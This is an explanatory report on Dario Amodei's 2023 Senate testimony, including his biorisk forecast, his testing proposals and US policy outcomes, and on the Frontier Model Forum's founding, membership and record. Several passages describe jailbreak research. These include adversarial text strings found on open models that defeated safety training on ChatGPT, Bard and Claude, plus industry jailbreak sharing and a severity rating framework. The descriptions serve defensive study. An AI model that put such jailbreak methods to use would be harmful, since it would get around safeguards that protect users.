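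The forecast was for the period between July 2025 and July 2026. Two months before that period, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, designed mainly to stop people from using it to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model crossed the relevant threshold in its scaling policy, but it could no longer rule this out. The decision fits the forecast, but it was a precaution taken by the same company that had made the forecast.

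Findings from independent studies are mixed. The best evidence for Amodei's warning is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025. It consists of difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Models had evidently acquired much of the expert knowledge that worried Amodei.

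An AI model can answer questions correctly without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation, tested how much models help in a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. All of them attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks similar to steps in work with viruses, some with AI models and the internet and the others with the internet alone. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, against nearly 7% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little. An earlier study by RAND, an American research institute, also found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI, but it used models from 2023 and is weak evidence about whether the forecast was right.

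Amodei seems to have been about right on what models would know, but too early in predicting what novices could do with that knowledge. The trial is not conclusive, because it used models from the very start of the forecast period, and those of 2026 are much stronger. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those from cyberattacks, which suggests he did not think they had fully arrived. According to Constantin, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. The absence of an attack would not refute his forecast, which applied only if nobody put adequate safeguards in place.

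### What he asked Congress to do

Amodei wanted the United States to secure the "supply chain" of AI, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. He wanted to keep all of these away from dangerous actors and make frontier developers meet strict cybersecurity standards. When Hawley asked about banning Chinese components, Amodei said he knew little about that and worried more about where American products ended up. Hawley then raised a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, whose factories make many of the most advanced chips. Amodei replied that new factories in the United States might take five to seven years to build, and that he expected some of the worst dangers sooner than that.

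The government did part of what Amodei asked on chips. It had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there. In 2026, Amodei was still asking for a legal standard for model security.

Amodei mainly asked for compulsory testing. He compared AI models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if designed badly. Under his proposal, companies would have to test new models at regular points during training and again before release. Outside testers, including national security experts in government, would take part. Companies could not sell a model that failed, a condition the White House commitments did not include.

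He also wrote that because AI systems are so hard to control, strict standards might lead to a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, and that this "may be a ...". He hoped that companies would instead race to be the first to meet the standards. In September 2026 he wrote that the idea of slowing AI had made "little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from the delay. The two positions are only just compatible, in that he opposed slowing down for its own sake but accepted a slowdown if models kept failing their tests.

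Congress did not pass such a law, and for a time Anthropic stopped asking for one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. Anthropic had asked lawmakers to narrow the state's power to act against companies that had not yet caused harm. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws, including California's SB 53, that required companies to disclose their safety procedures.

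Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so laws written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That argument is sensible, but it is in tension with his testimony. He told the senators that the science of testing was "in its infancy" and asked for compulsory tests anyway, because he thought there was little time.

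In the same essay, he returned to his 2023 request in more detail. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed.

Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the text only put the published proposal into legal language for a few congressional offices (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". The Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. In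 November Amodei was still proposing principles for a federal law, now including limits on how fast companies could let AI improve itself. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought even this was too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he called for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate a slowdown with China.

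Amodei's remaining request was for money to improve the tests, through NIST and a proposed national research resource that would give academics access to computing power. He told Blumenthal that without good measurement, any regulator would be a "rubber stamp". This request fared better than his others. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST within months, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the research resource in January 2024. These bodies could measure a model's dangers but had no power to stop its release.

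### Google, open models and a new agency

Hawley was more worried about who would control AI than about what it might do by itself. He asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, and Amodei agreed that press reports of its size were "broadly correct". Amodei said that Google controlled no board seats, that the relationship was mainly about hardware, and that the investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing. When Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine, Amodei would say only that this was not happening at present. Hawley replied that what counts as ethical AI depends on who controls it. He had a point, since a company that relies on an investor for its computing power may have to listen to that investor even if the investor has no seat on the board.

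Amodei thought that small and medium-sized open models, whose weights anyone can download, were useful and that those already public posed fairly limited risks. He was more concerned about larger ones to come. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block a user or change the model, but it can do none of this once it has released the weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones would also have hurt its competitors. But Bengio, a longtime supporter of open software, went further than Amodei and said that governments should stop companies from releasing more large models in this way. Russell wanted developers to consider legal liability and compared them to a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets.

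Both scientists wanted a new federal agency. Bengio argued that Congress could not write every necessary protection into law in advance and that the country needed a single voice in talks with other governments. Amodei was "very agnostic" about whether to create an agency or extend the powers of existing ones, as long as it happened fast. He told the senators to aim for 2025 or 2026 and warned that without restraints by then "we're going to have a really bad time". By 2026 he favoured something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, though he would also accept private testers supervised by the government.

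Bengio also called for licences for developers of powerful AI, and for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Russell proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. He also wanted the government to remove from the market any system that broke the rules until its maker could show that it would never do so again. He said that roughly $10 billion a month was flowing into companies trying to build human-level AI. No public agency could match that, but the threat of a recall would give those companies a reason to spend some of the money on understanding their own systems. Amodei agreed that regulators would need a way to recall models, because some would pass testing and still turn out to be unsafe.

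## The founding of the Frontier Model Forum on July 26

The day after Amodei asked the Senate for compulsory testing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary industry body for the safe development of frontier models. The four companies thereby kept a promise they had made at the White House five days earlier to "establish or join a forum" on safety standards.

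### What the founders announced

In the joint announcement, Anthropic (2023) and its partners gave the Forum four objectives:

- to advance research on AI safety, including independent and standardised tests of models
- to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models
- to share knowledge about risks with governments, academics, civil society and other companies
- to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks

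The founders chose three areas of work for the first year: best practices, safety research, and secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. The research would begin with a "strong focus" on a public library of evaluations, so that anyone could test models the same way. The founders also promised a charter and an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds, and planned to consult governments and civil society in the following weeks on the Forum's design.

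A company could join if it developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety, and was willing to contribute to joint projects. But the announcement defined frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excluded every model then released, including the founders' own. A company couldn't qualify by releasing a better model either, because that model would immediately become the most advanced existing one.

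The founders obviously didn't mean this, and the Forum later changed the definition. By September 2024, the Forum's *Our mission* defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperformed all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". A model released in July 2024 therefore had to beat GPT-4 and Claude 2, but not the best models of that summer. The Forum chose a broad definition so that it could include more companies able to contribute.

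### Why rivals would cooperate

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in the announcement that it was vital for companies building the most powerful models to agree on safety practices, and that the Forum could act quickly. Amodei expected the Forum to play a "vital role" in coordinating best practices and sharing research.

The companies have good practical reasons to cooperate. Testing costs money and delays releases, so a careful company may lose customers to a careless one unless both follow the same standard. Rivals' models also share many weaknesses. The day after the launch, Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They had used open models to find strings of text that defeated safety training, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Claude. A company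 that finds such an attack on its own model can warn other companies so that they can protect their users.

### Was it a lobby?

On the day of the launch, Fortune described the Forum in a headline as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) interviewed Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan said that any organisation's attempt to influence policy can count as lobbying, and that companies do it for their shareholders. He expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but to use it anyway, because developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. Regulators "will always be behind", he said. He thought policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence. That is reasonable in principle, but it puts the burden on people who know less about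 the technology than the companies do.

The Forum "does not engage in lobbying", according to the 2026 edition of its *Our mission*. This is its own policy, since American law allows it to lobby as a 501(c)(6), the tax category for trade associations. By September 2026 it had submitted five sets of comments to the US government, according to its *Publications*. Federal lobbying law generally exempts testimony to Congress and comments that an agency has publicly requested, but both would count as lobbying under Fagan's broader definition.

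The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that he would not advocate specific policies (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels", and to clarify what companies could share under competition and export law. This is policy advice that suits the Forum's members, though it is mild and may well be right.

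The ban on lobbying probably restricts those members little, since each can still lobby on its own. They also control the Forum, whose board has one representative from each company. At least four of the six representatives work in policy or public affairs, judging by their titles in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Calling the Forum a lobby is a little unfair, since it mostly publishes technical advice, but these companies write the advice they are supposed to follow.

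### Who was missing

Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the White House commitments but were not among the founders. The founders also included no smaller developers and no company that mainly released open models. Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download eight days earlier.

Some readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many users worry about catastrophic risks from AI, considered Meta's absence a good sign. Commenting on a copy of the announcement by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI, one argued that membership must involve some real restraint if Meta was staying out, and that the Frontier Model Forum might have been for show if Meta had joined without changing its approach. Another was surprised to see Microsoft included, because its safety record seemed poor.

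Meta and Amazon joined on May 20, 2024. Two months later, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, its largest open model at the time, so membership had evidently not changed its approach to open release. In February 2025, however, it published a safety framework that provided for withholding especially dangerous models.

No other company had joined by June 2026. The six members are all of the original White House signatories except Inflection, most of whose staff moved to Microsoft in 2024. Forum members scored highest when Wang and colleagues checked compliance with the White House commitments, though they are also the largest developers and had the most to report. The Forum now requires members to show a track record on safety and the resources to develop or deploy frontier models "at scale", which is probably difficult for a small company.

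### What the Forum delivered

| Promise of July 2023 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best practices | Kept, after a slow start |
| Support for safety research | Kept, on a small scale |
| Public library of evaluations | Not delivered |
| Information sharing | Kept among members, but not yet with governments |
| Governance and funding | Kept, with a company-run board and members' fees |
| Advisory board | Apparently never formed |
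| AI for society's problems | Dropped from the Forum's aims by September 2024 |

The founders hired Meserole in October 2023 from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank where he had directed work on AI. They announced his appointment on the same day as an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The money came from the four companies and from philanthropists, including Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund was about a thousandth of the $10 billion in monthly investment that Russell had described to senators.

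The fund has still paid for some useful work. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, so Anthropic helped fund the best outside evidence for Amodei's warning about biology. Another funded about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help people make bacterial weapons. In late 2025, the Forum was withholding these prompts pending a review of whether they were safe to publish.

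The Meridian Institute, an outside body, originally ran the fund. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Researchers who test the companies' models now apply for money from an organisation that those companies oversee. The Forum is small, with revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, an average of $500,000 per member.

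The Forum published only two briefs on best practices in its first year, one defining red-teaming and the other on measuring the computation used to train a model. By September 2026 it had published 18 briefs and five longer technical reports, none of which members have to follow. Many of them explain how to write and apply safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, including how to set thresholds for dangerous abilities and when to bring in outside assessors.

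The Forum has published taxonomies of evaluations and advice on running them, but not the public library of tests that its founders had made their first priority in research. There is a good argument against publishing tests in biology and cybersecurity, because detailed dangerous questions could help an attacker, and a model trained on them may get a misleading score, but this argument does not apply to every kind of test.

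In July 2023 and again in October, the founders promised to set up the advisory board "over the coming months". The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* still had the same wording in May 2024. In September 2024, the Forum was still planning a "global advisory board" with members from academia and civil society. By September 2026, it had removed the plan from its governance description, and its list of announcements did not mention such a board. The founders had presented the board as a way to bring in outside perspectives on strategy, and nothing seems to have replaced it.

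### How the companies share information

Amodei had told senators that Anthropic was piloting a way to disclose risks to other laboratories. The Forum did not announce a formal information-sharing agreement until March 2025, twenty months after its launch. All six members signed it. They had spent the previous year working with lawyers to define what rivals could share and to establish legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before then, the Forum passed on some warnings informally, including about jailbreaks that Anthropic had found.

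Suppose that Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak that makes Claude help with a cyberattack. Going by the terms described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the process would be roughly this:

1. Anthropic checks that the discovery falls into one of three categories: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats to models, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; or dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks.
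2. Anthropic decides whether to share it. The agreement is voluntary.
3. If it does, it sends the details to other members in confidence. The Forum's legal and technical arrangements are meant to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law.
4. The recipients may use the information for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. They could test their own models with the jailbreak or train them to resist it, but they could not use it to build a more capable product.

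Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum says these exchanges have led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it has not published how many warnings members sent or how quickly anyone acted on them. Outsiders can't tell whether companies share most of what they find or only what they are comfortable sharing.

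The arrangement also has a commercial use. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were using the Forum to share information about rivals that copied their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation costs much less than developing a comparable model from scratch. Meserole told Congress that it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, which is a real safety concern. But cheap copies also force down prices, so the companies would want to stop them even if the copies were safe. Sharing this information is a better example of what worried critics in 2023 than anything the Forum has said to regulators.

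Governments do not take part in the agreement, although the founders had promised a mechanism that included them. Several members have separate voluntary arrangements with the US government. The Forum argues that sharing a warning with other companies should not by itself create a legal duty to report it, because companies would then share less. That is probably true of minor flaws and near misses. Without such a duty, however, six competitors could know about a dangerous new ability before any public authority does, unless a separate law requires a report.

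In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Anthropic wrote in July that the plan would extend to "a broader range of third party actors". The Forum had not announced any outside participants by September.

The Frontier Model Forum has published some of its work on jailbreaks. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, from late 2026, describes a common method for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Assessors score how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A simple trick that enables many kinds of attack would therefore rank above one that takes an expert days and unlocks little. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until December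 21.

### Plans for another body

Three of the four founders are now planning a separate organisation to set standards. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. They originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

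*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed authority would set rules for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. These tasks go further than the Forum's voluntary advice, which suggests that the Forum's founders no longer think such advice is enough. The same month, Bill Gates also said that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

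The companies modeled their proposed authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA itself. The AI companies have not said what their authority could do to a member that broke its rules.
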